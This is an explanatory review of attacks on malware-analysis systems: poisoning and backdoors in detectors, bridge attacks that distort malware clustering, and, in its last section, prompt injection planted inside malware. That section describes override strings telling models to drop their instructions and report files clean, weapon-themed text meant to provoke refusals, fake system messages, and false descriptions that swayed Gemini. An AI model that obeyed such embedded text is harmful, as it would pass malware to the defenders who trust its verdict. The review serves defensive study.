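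*RAMP* later showed that an attacker without a copy of the network can do much better. Random bytes alone still worked badly, with 5.5% of marked malware evading MalConv when 1% of the update was planted. When the researchers first altered the harmless programs to look more like malware, the average rose to between 65% and 73%, depending on the kind of alteration, although the results varied widely between runs. A newer version of MalConv missed only about 14% in the same test, but with a trigger that other researchers had optimised, it missed 65% of marked malware without the altered programs and more than 99% with them.

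The attacker needs the detector to score many files before the update. The researchers tested about 1,000 versions of each of the 320 programs they planted, so an attacker would need at least 320,000 scores, which a query limit could prevent. The defences they tried after the files had entered the training set helped little. One defence, meant to isolate suspicious training files, found none of the 320 planted in MalConv's update and reduced the network's accuracy to 56%.

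### Malware with harmless labels

An attacker who can manipulate antivirus verdicts may prefer to plant actual malware. Dolejš and colleagues simulated this in a preliminary test on 12,500 files. They altered malware to look more harmless to a substitute model, added it to a detector's training data labelled as harmless, and retrained the detector. The smallest alteration, two additions to a program's list of imports, reduced recall the most.

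| Measure | Before poisoning | With 2.85% mislabelled files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Decision threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 |
| ROC AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 |

Recall fell considerably, but the threshold also rose, which by itself lowers both recall and the false positive rate, so the two recall figures are not directly comparable. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed, so the poisoned model ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as reliably as before. A fair comparison would measure both models' recall at the same false positive rate.

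A company could still suffer the full loss of recall if poisoning affected how it set the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If a company measures that rate on data containing malware labeled harmless, each planted file that the detector catches counts as a false positive, and the company will raise the threshold to compensate. This could explain the change in their experiment, though they do not discuss the cause. Setting the threshold on a small collection of vetted files would avoid the problem.

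Dolejš and colleagues also report that performance stayed stable when the planted malware had correct labels, but they give no figures for this.

Košťál and Jureček trained 99 classifiers on each of their two malware collections, varying the number of altered malicious files in the training set and the share of those files wrongly labelled harmless. In the collection sorted by family, 26.1% of the altered malware evaded the classifier before poisoning, and 92.8% evaded it when altered malware labelled harmless made up 0.5% of the training data. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

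Such a large jump may be hard to reproduce with more varied data. The unpoisoned classifier trained on the same collection detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection, and Košťál and Jureček acknowledge that it had overfitted, or learned peculiarities of its training files. The same automatic tools also produced both the planted files and the files used to measure evasion, so the classifier may have learned to associate traces of those tools with harmless software. In the more varied collection, which was sorted by type, 72.9% of the altered malware already evaded the classifier before poisoning, which left less room for an increase.

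When at least 90% of the planted malware was labeled correctly, the effect generally reversed, and the classifiers became better at detecting altered malware. At 80%, they became worse on the collection sorted by family but still improved on the one sorted by type. The damage therefore depends on how often the attacker's own files are labeled correctly. A company could label 99% of all its files correctly and still mislabel most of the attacker's.

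### What filtering costs

Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter made of three models, which examine a file's byte frequencies, its content (such as strings and libraries) and its structure. A file enters the training set automatically only if all three models agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of the files that nobody had tampered with. On a feed of 500,000 clean files, it would hold back

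500,000 × (1 − 0.845) = 77,500 files

An analyst would need almost 1,300 hours to spend one minute on each file the models disagree on. The company could discard these files instead, but they are probably the unusual ones that it most needs for retraining.

The 95.6% filtering rate applies to malware with eight added imports and eight added sections. The files with only two added imports did the most damage. Dolejš and colleagues give no filtering rate for those files, though they say the structural model can easily detect changes to imports.

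*Make Data Reliable* describes a filter for clean-label backdoors that removed more than 99% of the planted files and less than 0.1% of the others, which would be fewer than 500 files on the same feed. The filter uses SHAP to find suspicious files, identifies the trigger they share, and removes every file that contains it. This makes it more precise, but it can work only if the planted files share a recognisable trigger, which mislabelled malware may not have. The researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, so the filter might do worse against an attacker who designed a trigger to avoid it.

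### Attacking a classifier and a drift detector together

Some companies could use a drift detector to choose which new files their analysts read. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested backdoors against this setup on Windows and Android data in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most of their tests, an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual files. For the Windows data, 500 files is about 8% of one month's files.

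The company in this scenario also retrains on the most unusual files, so a planted program has to look unusual enough for the company to select it. But malware with the same trigger must later look ordinary enough to avoid review by an analyst.

Planting more files sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a file's features and then reconstruct them. To reconstruct many planted files, the autoencoder has to keep them distinct, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless group. It therefore places files with the trigger further away, where the drift detector is more likely to flag them. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance from the centre doubled when the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance did not increase in this way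 on the Windows data.

The planted files were often unnecessary. In the best case, adding the largest trigger to malware got all of it past the unpoisoned Windows classifier, so poisoning could not raise the success rate further. With a much smaller trigger, planting 1,000 files raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.5% when the attacker designed the trigger on one substitute model, but lowered it from 78.5% to 73.7% when the attacker used another.

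Yang, Lie and Papernot gave the attacker only a tenth of the original training data, which is fairly realistic. But they changed features without building programs, and every new file in the update came from the attacker. A real update would also contain many ordinary files, which might weaken the backdoor or change how the autoencoder places the planted files.

### Which results depend on wrong labels

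Whether an attack needs wrong labels depends mostly on whether the attacker plants malware or harmless programs.

| Experiment | Planted files | Labels needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolejš and colleagues | Altered malware | Wrong | Reported no harm with correct labels, but gave no figures |
| Košťál and Jureček | Altered malware | Wrong | Correct labels generally improved detection |
| D’Onghia and colleagues, random bytes | Malware or harmless programs | Wrong for a strong effect | Correct labels mostly failed on MalConv and partly worked on AvastNet |
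| D’Onghia and colleagues, designed signals | Harmless programs | Correct | Worked every time with a copy of the network, at most 38% of the time without its parameters |
| Severi and colleagues, Utomo and colleagues, Yang, Chen and colleagues, *RAMP* | Harmless programs | Correct | Worked, but the attacker needed to know the features or see scores |
| Yang, Lie and Papernot | Harmless programs | Correct | Worked, but often added little to evasion |

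Accurate labelling protects a company against planted malware, and can even turn it into useful training data, but it doesn't stop a clean-label backdoor, which relies on the company correctly labelling the planted programs as harmless. Analysts who checked a random sample of new training files could discover that many labels were wrong, but the label on a harmless program with a trigger would be correct. To detect the backdoor, they would have to look for what the planted programs have in common or notice that many came from the same source.

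## Injecting files that distort malware clusters

A clustering system groups files without using labels, so an attacker can distort the groups just by getting suitable files into the collection. However, *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) notes that most studies cluster only malware and assume that a detector has already removed the harmless files. A planted file therefore usually has to look malicious, which is easy for a malware writer to arrange.

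### What clusters are for

Security companies use clusters to find new families, write signatures and decide what analysts should look at next. *Online Clustering of Known and Emerging Malware Families* (Jurečková, Jureček and Stamp, 2024) describes a system that sorts files into known and new families as they arrive, so that analysts receive similar files together. *Malware Clustering in the Wild*, a survey by S, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a project that grouped more than 600,000 ransomware files by their imported functions and headers, then automatically generated signatures for whole families.

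An attacker can damage this work by merging clusters. A cluster's signature comes from what its members have in common, and two unrelated families may share little except code that harmless programs also contain. The company then has to discard the signature, or it will flag harmless software.

Splitting a cluster wastes analysts' time and makes a malware family look less important. If a family of 300 files appears as 60 groups of five, analysts who start with the largest groups may never reach it. Hiding a few files inside an existing cluster is harder to notice, because the other clusters don't change and analysts have no reason to investigate.

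In each case the attacker's gain is indirect. A detector may still block a file in the wrong cluster, so the attacker mostly gains time before the company writes a signature or removal tool for the family.

### Misleading automatic signature writers

Researchers first studied this problem with worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Worms could spread faster than people could write signatures, so a 2005 research system called Polygraph was designed to generate signatures automatically. It collected suspicious network messages, found byte strings that they shared, and used those strings as a signature. A worm can scramble most of its code in every copy, but the few bytes that exploit a weakness in the target software usually have to stay the same, so a useful signature contains those bytes.

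Some of the collected messages were bound to be harmless, so Polygraph clustered the messages before generating two of its three types of signature. Each message began as its own cluster, and the system repeatedly merged the two clusters whose shared strings were rarest in ordinary traffic. The Polygraph paper reported that the system still worked when 80% of the messages were noise.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that deliberate noise was much more damaging. In their attack, every copy of the worm also sends a harmless decoy. The decoy shares random strings with that one copy but lacks the bytes that exploit the target. Because the random strings are rarer in ordinary traffic than the exploit bytes, Polygraph tends to group each copy with its own decoy instead of with the other copies. The exploit bytes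 are then not shared by all members of a cluster, so they don't enter the signature.

The decoys also carried fragments of common web traffic to mislead the third type of signature, which scores strings without clustering. Perdisci and colleagues ran two sets of tests with five copies of a simulated worm. With one decoy per copy (50% noise), Polygraph produced no useful signature of any type in 44% of runs in the first set and 20% in the second. With two decoys per copy, the attack succeeded in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively.

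The worm's author could easily have gotten decoys into the collection, because a honeypot stores whatever arrives. The attacker needed no feedback, but did need to know roughly how Polygraph worked. The weakest assumption is that the collector would keep harmless messages. In *Paragraph*, another paper from 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song point out that a monitor on the target computer can check whether a message takes over the software, which would exclude the decoys.

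They then showed that an attacker could evade Polygraph without decoys. Every message in this attack is a real, correctly labeled copy of the worm that also carries 400 strings the worm does not need. Polygraph puts all 400 into the signature. The worm then stops including one of them, so the signature no longer matches. Once the system has caught a new copy and updated the signature, the worm drops another string.

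Newsome and colleagues estimated how many of a million vulnerable computers a worm would infect before a system watching 1,000 internet addresses could write a correct signature. A worm that picks addresses at random contacts about 1,000 vulnerable computers for every copy the system sees. If the system needs five copies, the worm infects 4,990 computers first. If the system needs 400, the worm infects about 330,000 rather than 400,000, because it increasingly contacts computers it has already infected. The calculation assumes that every new signature reaches all computers instantly, which favours the defender.

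Clustering does not help against this attack. If all the copies end up in one cluster, the signature is the same as it would have been without clustering. If they end up in several, each cluster's signature includes even more unnecessary strings and matches fewer future copies. A less demanding signature did help. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms. When each copy carried a random selection of the extra strings, Hamsa's signature missed 5% of new copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph's missed 70%.

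### Joining two clusters with one file

Later work moved from network messages to clusters of malware files, and much of it concerns single-linkage clustering. This method starts with every file in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their closest members. It stops when all remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen cutoff distance. Two files therefore share a cluster whenever a chain of files connects them with no step longer than the cutoff.

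An attacker can exploit this by submitting a file that fills a gap in the chain. Malheur, an open-source clustering tool, turns each program's sandbox record into a list with a 1 for each type of event the program caused and a 0 for each type it did not. It then treats each list as a vector and scales it to length 1, so that programs that caused many types of event can be compared fairly with programs that caused few.

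Suppose there are only two types of event, opening a network connection and deleting a file. A program that only deletes files is at (0, 1) and one that only opens connections is at (1, 0). The distance between them is

√(1² + 1²) = 1.41

With a cutoff of 1.0, they form two clusters. The attacker now submits a program that does both. Its list is (1, 1), which Malheur scales to (0.71, 0.71), and its distance from each of the other programs is

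√(0.71² + 0.29²) = 0.77

Both steps are now shorter than the cutoff, so all three programs form a single cluster. The attacker has merged two clusters without altering any file in either. Researchers call the added file a bridge.

If the cutoff stays fixed, adding files to a single-linkage system can merge existing clusters but cannot split them, because every existing chain remains. The experiments show that this does not hold for a system that adjusts its cutoff.

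### The Malheur experiments

In 2014, Biggio and colleagues tested bridges on Malheur with two malware collections. The older contained 3,131 files gathered in the three years up to August 2009, and the other contained 657 files from five families common in 2013. They used half of each collection to find the best cutoff and attacked the other half, then repeated this five times with different random halves.

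On the older collection, the strongest attack reduced 40 clusters to five when planted files made up 2% of the data, and to one at 5%. Half the collection is about 1,566 files, so 2% is only about 31 planted files, or roughly one for each merger. The positions of the planted files mattered much more than their number. Files with randomly chosen additions did almost nothing, because they landed far from everything else and formed clusters of their own.

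The attack was less successful on the newer collection. It merged some clusters, but further files then had no effect because the planned bridges were too far from the clusters they were meant to join. Biggio and colleagues suggest that having fewer features left the attacker fewer possible positions. This is possible, because a program that shows only behaviour A and one that shows A and B are 0.77 apart, more than this collection's average cutoff of 0.63, and no program can show only part of B. But the newer collection had 78 features and the older one 85, a small difference to explain such different results. The five families may instead have been further apart.

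To measure the damage, Biggio and colleagues compared the clusters before and after the attack:

d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y is a table with a row for each original file and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the file belongs to the cluster. Multiplying Y by its transpose Yᵀ gives a table with a row and a column for every file and a 1 wherever two files share a cluster. Y′ describes the clusters after the attack, leaving out the planted files. The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each pair of files appears twice in the table, so

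d = √(2 × number of pairs whose grouping changed)

For example, merging two clusters of two files each changes the grouping of four pairs, so d is √8, or about 2.83.

On the newer collection d reached 250, which the paper interprets as 250 changed pairs among 329 files. That overlooks the square root. By the formula, the number of changed pairs is

250² / 2 = 31,250

There are 53,956 pairs among 329 files, so the attack changed the grouping of 58% of the pairs. A rough check supports this reading. If the original clusters had matched the five families exactly and the attack had merged them all, d would have been about 293. The stalled attack had therefore done most of the damage it could, and the paper understates its result.

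### When the system adjusts its cutoff

A year earlier, Biggio and colleagues had tested bridges on a system that could change its number of clusters in response. They described each of 475 malicious files by six statistics of its web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The setup was a simplified version of an existing method for writing network signatures. The system found about nine clusters at first, and between 20 and 25 clusters after the more effective attacks had added up to 25 files.

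The attack mainly split clusters this time. In the most effective version, the worst-affected original cluster was spread over an average of 2.8 new ones per run, and there was little merging. This is probably because the system has to lower its cutoff to keep two bridged clusters apart, which also breaks up clusters whose members are less alike. A company that tightens its settings after noticing mergers may therefore end up with split clusters instead.

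In this test, the system always chose the grouping closest to the one it would have produced without an attack. No real system could do that, because it would already need to know the undisturbed clusters. Biggio and colleagues designed the test this way to estimate the minimum damage. A system that had to choose its cutoff from the contaminated data would probably do worse.

They repeated the test on 990 images of handwritten digits, with 784 features per image. Planting about two images was enough to raise the number of clusters from three to 100, the maximum allowed. Random images had no such effect. With more features, a random image was less likely to land in a gap between clusters, but a well-informed attacker had more ways to bridge them.

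### What these attackers knew and could do

The attackers in both studies had perfect knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the other files in the collection. An attacker could realistically know the features and algorithm of an open-source tool like Malheur, but knowing every other file is much less realistic. Attackers need that knowledge because a bridge has to fit between particular files. They could instead collect similar malware from the same public sources and use it to plan the bridges, but neither study tested how well such bridges would work on the real collection.

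The Malheur attacker also knew the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues argue that a real attacker could guess low and use more files, which is plausible. If features could take any value, crossing a gap of 1.4 with a cutoff of 0.49 would take two evenly spaced files. An attacker who assumed a cutoff of 0.3 would use four. Guessing too high is worse, because a single step longer than the real cutoff keeps the chain from joining the clusters.

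The tests used Malheur's simplest description of behaviour, which records individual events and ignores their order. Malheur can also record short sequences of events. Biggio and colleagues believe this would not stop an attacker who controls everything the program does, and they may well be right. But adding one event would also create new sequences with the events before and after it, making it harder to place a file exactly where the attacker needs it.

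They also switched off a feature that makes Malheur faster by choosing a small set of representative files, called prototypes, and clustering those instead of the whole collection. Choosing prototypes works somewhat like complete-linkage clustering, a stricter method, and would have required a different attack. The results therefore do not cover the setting that a company with a large collection would be most likely to use.

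Finally, Biggio and colleagues changed lists of features and did not build or run any programs. They did limit the attacker to adding behaviours to real malware, since removing one might have broken the program. Someone with the source code can usually add an event easily. But the program would have to produce exactly the intended events in the company's sandbox, and a single unexpected one could move it away from its intended position.

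Even an attacker who overcame all this might not want to merge every cluster, as in the experiment, because analysts would notice if 40 clusters became one overnight. Merging two particular clusters would be less obvious and might take only a few files. If larger collections also need only about one file per merger, a company with millions of files is no safer from this narrower attack than one with a thousand. The studies did not test the narrower attack, since their attackers tried to do as much damage as possible.

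### Hiding inside an existing cluster

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues also tested hiding, but only on handwritten digits. They started with separate clusters of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 3, then gradually changed the 100 images of a 3 to look more like a 6. After moderate changes, the 3s joined the cluster of 6s, although an altered 3 could still look much like the original. After larger changes, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again.

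This happened because some of the half-changed images had been acting as bridges, and moving them closer to the 6s reopened the gap behind them. An attacker might therefore need to disguise only a few files, which would connect the undisguised ones to the target cluster. Biggio and colleagues suggested this but left it for future work, and a year later they still described hiding as an open problem for realistic malware features.

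A calculation with Malheur's features suggests that it could work. Suppose every member of a known family causes the same 40 types of event, and a new malicious program causes all of these and ten others. The distance between the new program and the family is

√(2 − 2 × √(40/50)) = 0.46

That is just inside the average cutoff of 0.49 for the older collection, so the program would join the family's cluster. With 15 event types of its own, it would be 0.54 away and would stay outside. The attacker could keep all of the program's malicious behaviour and add enough of the other family's. This is simpler than building a bridge between other people's clusters, because the attacker only has to know one family well.

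Systems that group files by static features may be even easier to mislead, because packing makes their groupings less reliable even without an attack. Vitale studied this problem in eleven widely used measures of static similarity. With little effort, an attacker could use an established family's packer to get files into its cluster, or pack every copy differently to split a family. Neither method requires knowing which clustering algorithm a company uses, although the results are less predictable than those of a planned bridge between clusters.

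### Clustering methods other than single linkage

Single linkage is unusually easy to bridge because it measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members alone. Complete linkage uses the two members that are furthest apart, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. The table uses the earlier example with two types of event, after the planted program has joined the cluster of the program at (0, 1).

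| Method | Distance from that cluster to the program at (1, 0) | Result with a cutoff of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.77 | One cluster |
| Average linkage | 1.09 | Two clusters |
| Complete linkage | 1.41 | Two clusters |

The planted program still ends up in one of the clusters but no longer merges them. However, Biggio and Roli (2014), in *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, designed a separate attack for complete linkage and report that it was effective on malware and handwritten digits.

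Malware researchers now use other methods more often. According to S and colleagues, K-means is the most common method based on cluster centres. It divides the files into a fixed number of clusters and assigns each file to the nearest centre, which is the average position of a cluster's members. A single file has little influence on an average. If an attacker adds ten files to a cluster of 100, all at the same distance from its centre, the centre moves by at most an eleventh of that distance. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues expected methods based on averages to resist poisoning better, but not necessarily hiding.

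The fixed number of clusters could be a separate weakness. A group of planted files far from all the others may take up one of the centres, and two real families might then have to share another. The attacker would need enough files for this arrangement to score better on the algorithm's objective, but would not need to know where the gaps between families are.

Density-based methods such as DBSCAN link dense files that are near each other. A file counts as dense only if it has at least a minimum number of neighbours within a given distance. If the minimum is five, one planted file between two clusters is usually not enough to join them. Several near-copies planted there might join them, unless the company removes near-duplicates first. Researchers have already designed an attack on DBSCAN that uses planted files as bridges between clusters.

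HDBSCAN, the method behind the ransomware signatures above, is a newer related method that adapts to regions of different density. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) attacks it with a program that tries many small changes and keeps those that disturb the clusters most. Such a search normally has to recluster the whole collection after every attempt. Sonic uses an algorithm similar to HDBSCAN that can update existing clusters, so it reprocesses only the attacker's files. On 4,000 images, 1% of them controlled by the attacker, this made the attack 27 times faster on average, with about the same effect.

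The attack also worked to some extent on methods it was not designed for. Changes prepared against the HDBSCAN substitute carried over best to other algorithms, and average and complete linkage resisted the attack better than single linkage did. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which algorithm a company uses. But Sonic's attacker knew the rest of the collection and changed numerical features within a set limit. The tests used images and newsgroup posts, so they show a weakness in HDBSCAN but not that anyone could build malware to exploit it.

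Some systems group files by a hash, a short code computed from part of a file, such as its list of imports. If a system groups only files with the same value of one hash, an attacker can join a group by copying the relevant part of a member, but cannot connect two groups, because each file has only one value. A system that links files when any one of several hashes matches is more exposed, because a file with one family's icon and another family's imports would connect the two, much as in single linkage. Fuzzy hashes, which change gradually as a file changes, allow partial matches and are closer to the distance-based methods. Grouping by fuzzy hash also leaves many files ungrouped. In one study that S and colleagues describe, a density-based method left up to 68% of a collection of malware for internet-connected devices unclustered.

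Learned clustering adds another step that an attacker might influence. A neural network compresses each file's features, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the compressed versions. If the network trains on the files being clustered, planted files could change how it compresses other files and how the algorithm groups them. The effect would be hard to predict, and planting more files might backfire, as it sometimes did with the drift detectors in the previous section.

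There is little direct evidence of how these newer systems would perform against an attacker with real malware. Villani and colleagues say that attacks on clustering have been studied far less than attacks on classifiers, and the experiments with malware described here date from 2013 and 2014. Those results do not necessarily apply to K-means or HDBSCAN, but there is little reason to be confident in the newer methods either.

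### Making clusters harder to distort

In response to the bridge attacks, Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017) said it was critical to understand and design around the weaknesses of hierarchical clustering, which includes single and complete linkage. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested that a company could use fewer features, or ones that are harder to manipulate, so that an attacker has fewer places to put a bridge. The results on the newer Malheur collection are weak support for this, and coarser features would also make it harder to tell real families apart. Biggio and colleagues also suggested treating clustering as a game in which the algorithm anticipates the attacker's best move, but their papers did not develop or test such an algorithm.

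They also proposed a link with research on stability, which studies how much clusters change when the data changes slightly. A company could apply this by removing a few files at a time, reclustering the rest and checking whether any large clusters split. A merger that depends on one or two recent uploads is worth investigating. The check would produce some false alarms, because a genuine intermediate version of a malware family can also be the only link between older and newer versions. An attacker could defeat the simplest form of this check by planting several bridges in the same gap.

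Monitoring cluster quality would catch only some attacks. *Clustering Malware at Scale* recommends homogeneity as the main measure, because clusters that each contain a single family are the most useful to analysts. Homogeneity falls when an attacker merges two families but not when an attacker splits one family into fifty pure fragments, so a company would also have to measure how widely each family is scattered. Both measures require reliable family names, which are scarce for new malware.

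Limiting what new files can change may be a more reliable protection. Malheur can already assign a new file to an existing cluster if it is close enough to a member, without recomputing the clusters. If a company builds its main clusters from files it trusts and only assigns public uploads to them, no upload can merge or split those clusters, though hiding would still be possible. The system should also not count newly assigned files as members when it places later ones, or an attacker could extend a cluster step by step towards another.

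To find new families, the company still has to group the files that match no existing cluster. It has no trusted examples of those families, and an attacker's files may make up a much larger share of this smaller collection.

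## Text inside malware aimed at language-model analysts

Classifying or clustering a file does not show what it does, so someone still has to read it. Security companies now use large language models for part of this work, since they can explain code in plain language in seconds. Some malware authors have responded by adding text to their files that makes sense only as input to a language model.

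### What a language model sees of a file

Scripts are the simplest case because their source code is already text. VirusTotal's Code Insight describes code snippets in ordinary language, and Microsoft's Defender offers a similar analysis of files, as Choi, Jung and colleagues note in *ALIBI* (2026). For a compiled program, a decompiler such as Ghidra first reconstructs approximate source code. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), the model receives this code with instructions to look for suspicious functions and answer only "True" or "False". Many programs are too long for a model to read in full, so other systems send selected facts, such as readable strings, section names and imported functions. They may also send logs or a record of the program's behavior in a sandbox.

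Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which analysts let a model such as OpenAI's o3 operate their tools and sometimes run commands on a computer.

In all these setups, the model receives the analyst's instructions and the file's contents through the same channel. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) points out that current models have no dependable boundary between the two. A sentence in the file that resembles an instruction may therefore affect the model as if the analyst had written it. This is indirect prompt injection, which NIST lists in its branch for generative AI.

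### Why the attack is so cheap

A numerical classifier doesn't interpret the words in a comment, which change its features slightly at most. To mislead such a classifier, an attacker usually needs a copy of the model, a good substitute or many answers from the target. Prompt injection against a language model requires none of these. The attacker doesn't have to calculate gradients, which show how each small change would affect a model's output, and can write a comment with almost no effort. Comments and unused strings don't affect how a program runs, so the altered malware works as before.

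An attacker can deliver text to the model in any file that reaches it, without influencing labels or training. The attacker's main disadvantage is not knowing which model will read the file, what instructions it will have, or whether another program will remove the comments first. The attacker can easily test the text on a public model, but text that works there may not work on a security product.

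*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes work by Crawford and colleagues, who used an automated search to find strings that survived compilation and decompilation and misled a model analysing the program through Ghidra. The attackers observed so far seem to have written much simpler text.

### The first samples, in 2025

Check Point Research published the first public report of such text in June 2025, after finding it in a Windows program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal early that month. The program's unknown author had named it Skynet and used a string in it to tell any model to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both treated the string as ordinary data and continued their analysis.

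Skynet may have been only an experiment. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that it was definitely not as sophisticated as a state's malware.

Another sample, a script named FRUITSHELL, may be older. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey from Cisco's security research group Talos, calls it the first malware of this kind. FRUITSHELL gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and a comment at the top describes the script to language models as harmless arithmetic that they need not analyse. Google's threat analysts reported attackers using it. However, Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, so its author may not have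 been a criminal.

Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the identical comment in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. This shows that the technique spreads easily, but not that it works, since people can copy a comment without testing it.

### The Hades campaign

In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of scientific and other packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The malware stole software developers' passwords and access keys. StepSecurity (2026) named the attacks the Hades campaign and attributed them to the group behind the earlier Miasma campaign. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found 37 malicious package versions, and that the malware resembles earlier work by the group TeamPCP.

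Its main JavaScript file began with a long comment, which a computer skips when it runs the file. StepSecurity describes the comment as instructions to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* instead describes fake system instructions and content meant to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model refuses or becomes confused before it reaches the malicious code. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says this content concerned nuclear and biological weapons. Both interpretations could be right, since one comment can serve several purposes and the attackers changed their packages often.

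The evidence that the comment worked is weak. Socket says it can disrupt weak systems, which pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, but names no product that it misled. The Tom's Hardware headline *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the effect as established. *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (Report, 2026), which cites Tom's Hardware, adds that Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis when the researchers tested it. Socket's post on the later packages mentions no such test. Even if Claude did stop, a general-purpose model's refusal to continue does not show that a security product would let a package through.

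There is equally little evidence that products resisted the comment. Socket's own AI scanner identified one of the related packages as malicious, but that package contained only a loader and not the JavaScript file with the comment, so the detection doesn't show that the scanner could resist it.

### The macOS backdoor

A more elaborate attempt became public on 24 June 2026, although someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May, before the reports on Hades. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, describes a program that steals data from Macs and gives its operator remote control of them. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity.

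The program contains 38 false system messages, totalling about 3.5 kilobytes. They report problems such as expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures, in a format like the one an automated analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from a file's contents. They are meant to make the model treat its own session as failed and stop the analysis early or refuse to continue. Earlier samples relied on a single block of text.

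SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test of the messages on any model or product. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file at the time of the report. This should not count as evidence that the injected messages work, because signature engines do not follow instructions. They may have had no matching signature.

### The script that ESET calls GuardBreaker

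In August 2026, the antivirus company ESET described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that the group uses to install further malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group has previously broken into organisations and passed selected targets to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

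The attackers added a comment requesting help with a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted to make a model refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. Because this attack exploits the model's safety training, a model that refuses dangerous requests more readily may be easier to disrupt.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected its target's defences to include some kind of AI system. This is plausible, because the group's malware had also checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But ESET does not report that the target had such a system or that the comment stopped one.

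ESET also describes a package whose author repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. The repetition was probably meant to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. This attack depends on the model running out of room, not on its following an instruction or refusing a request.

### How often injected text works

The contents of these files are strong evidence of intent, because nobody imitates an analysis tool's messages by accident. None of the reports on these cases shows that the text worked against a real product, either by causing a wrong verdict or by stopping the analysis so that the file got through. The two models that Check Point Research tested ignored the text.

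The broadest measurement is Fetterman's Talos survey, published in October 2026, which covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so the average across all techniques must be lower. A steered result in these tests does not necessarily mean that a security product would have missed the file.

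Still, a 35% success rate would be useful to an attacker who pays nothing for each attempt. If a company runs the model once on each file and relies on its answer alone, about one in three of the attacker's files might get the result the attacker wants. A company that also uses signatures and a sandbox would miss far fewer, and the text could reveal the attack.

The number of samples is a poor guide to how common the technique is. Talos searches specifically for text addressed to language models, so its 84 samples may be a fair count of what it could confirm, but other researchers may have found files that it missed. The number is tiny beside the hundreds of thousands of malicious files that Kaspersky detects every day. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) suggests that malware involving AI in any way is also rare. Of its 405 samples, only 12 appeared on computers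 protected by Cortex XDR, a security product from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' uploads. Unit 42 also counted AI-written malware and malware that merely imitates an AI brand, so its figures do not measure prompt injection.

### A false explanation instead of an order

Controlled tests show that attackers could make more effective samples than those found so far. Choi and colleagues compared two kinds of injected text using 50 malicious Windows programs. One was an order to the model to change its verdict. The other was a coherent but false description of the program as a legitimate security product, which would explain why it watched other programs or recorded the screen.

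The attacker could add data that the program never runs and change some descriptive fields, but could not alter what the program does. The researchers wrote the text before the test and submitted each altered file to the model once, so they did not assume an attacker who learns from repeated answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the 50 original programs malicious. Direct orders changed none of these verdicts to harmless, whereas the false account changed 30 of them, or 86%. The suspicious functions remained visible in the evidence, but the model classed them as normal parts of a security product. In a second test on programs for Linux, the false account changed 16 of 40 verdicts.

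Two other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rated the threat as less serious or gave the same verdict with less confidence. A lower rating can still help the attacker if analysts read the most serious cases first.

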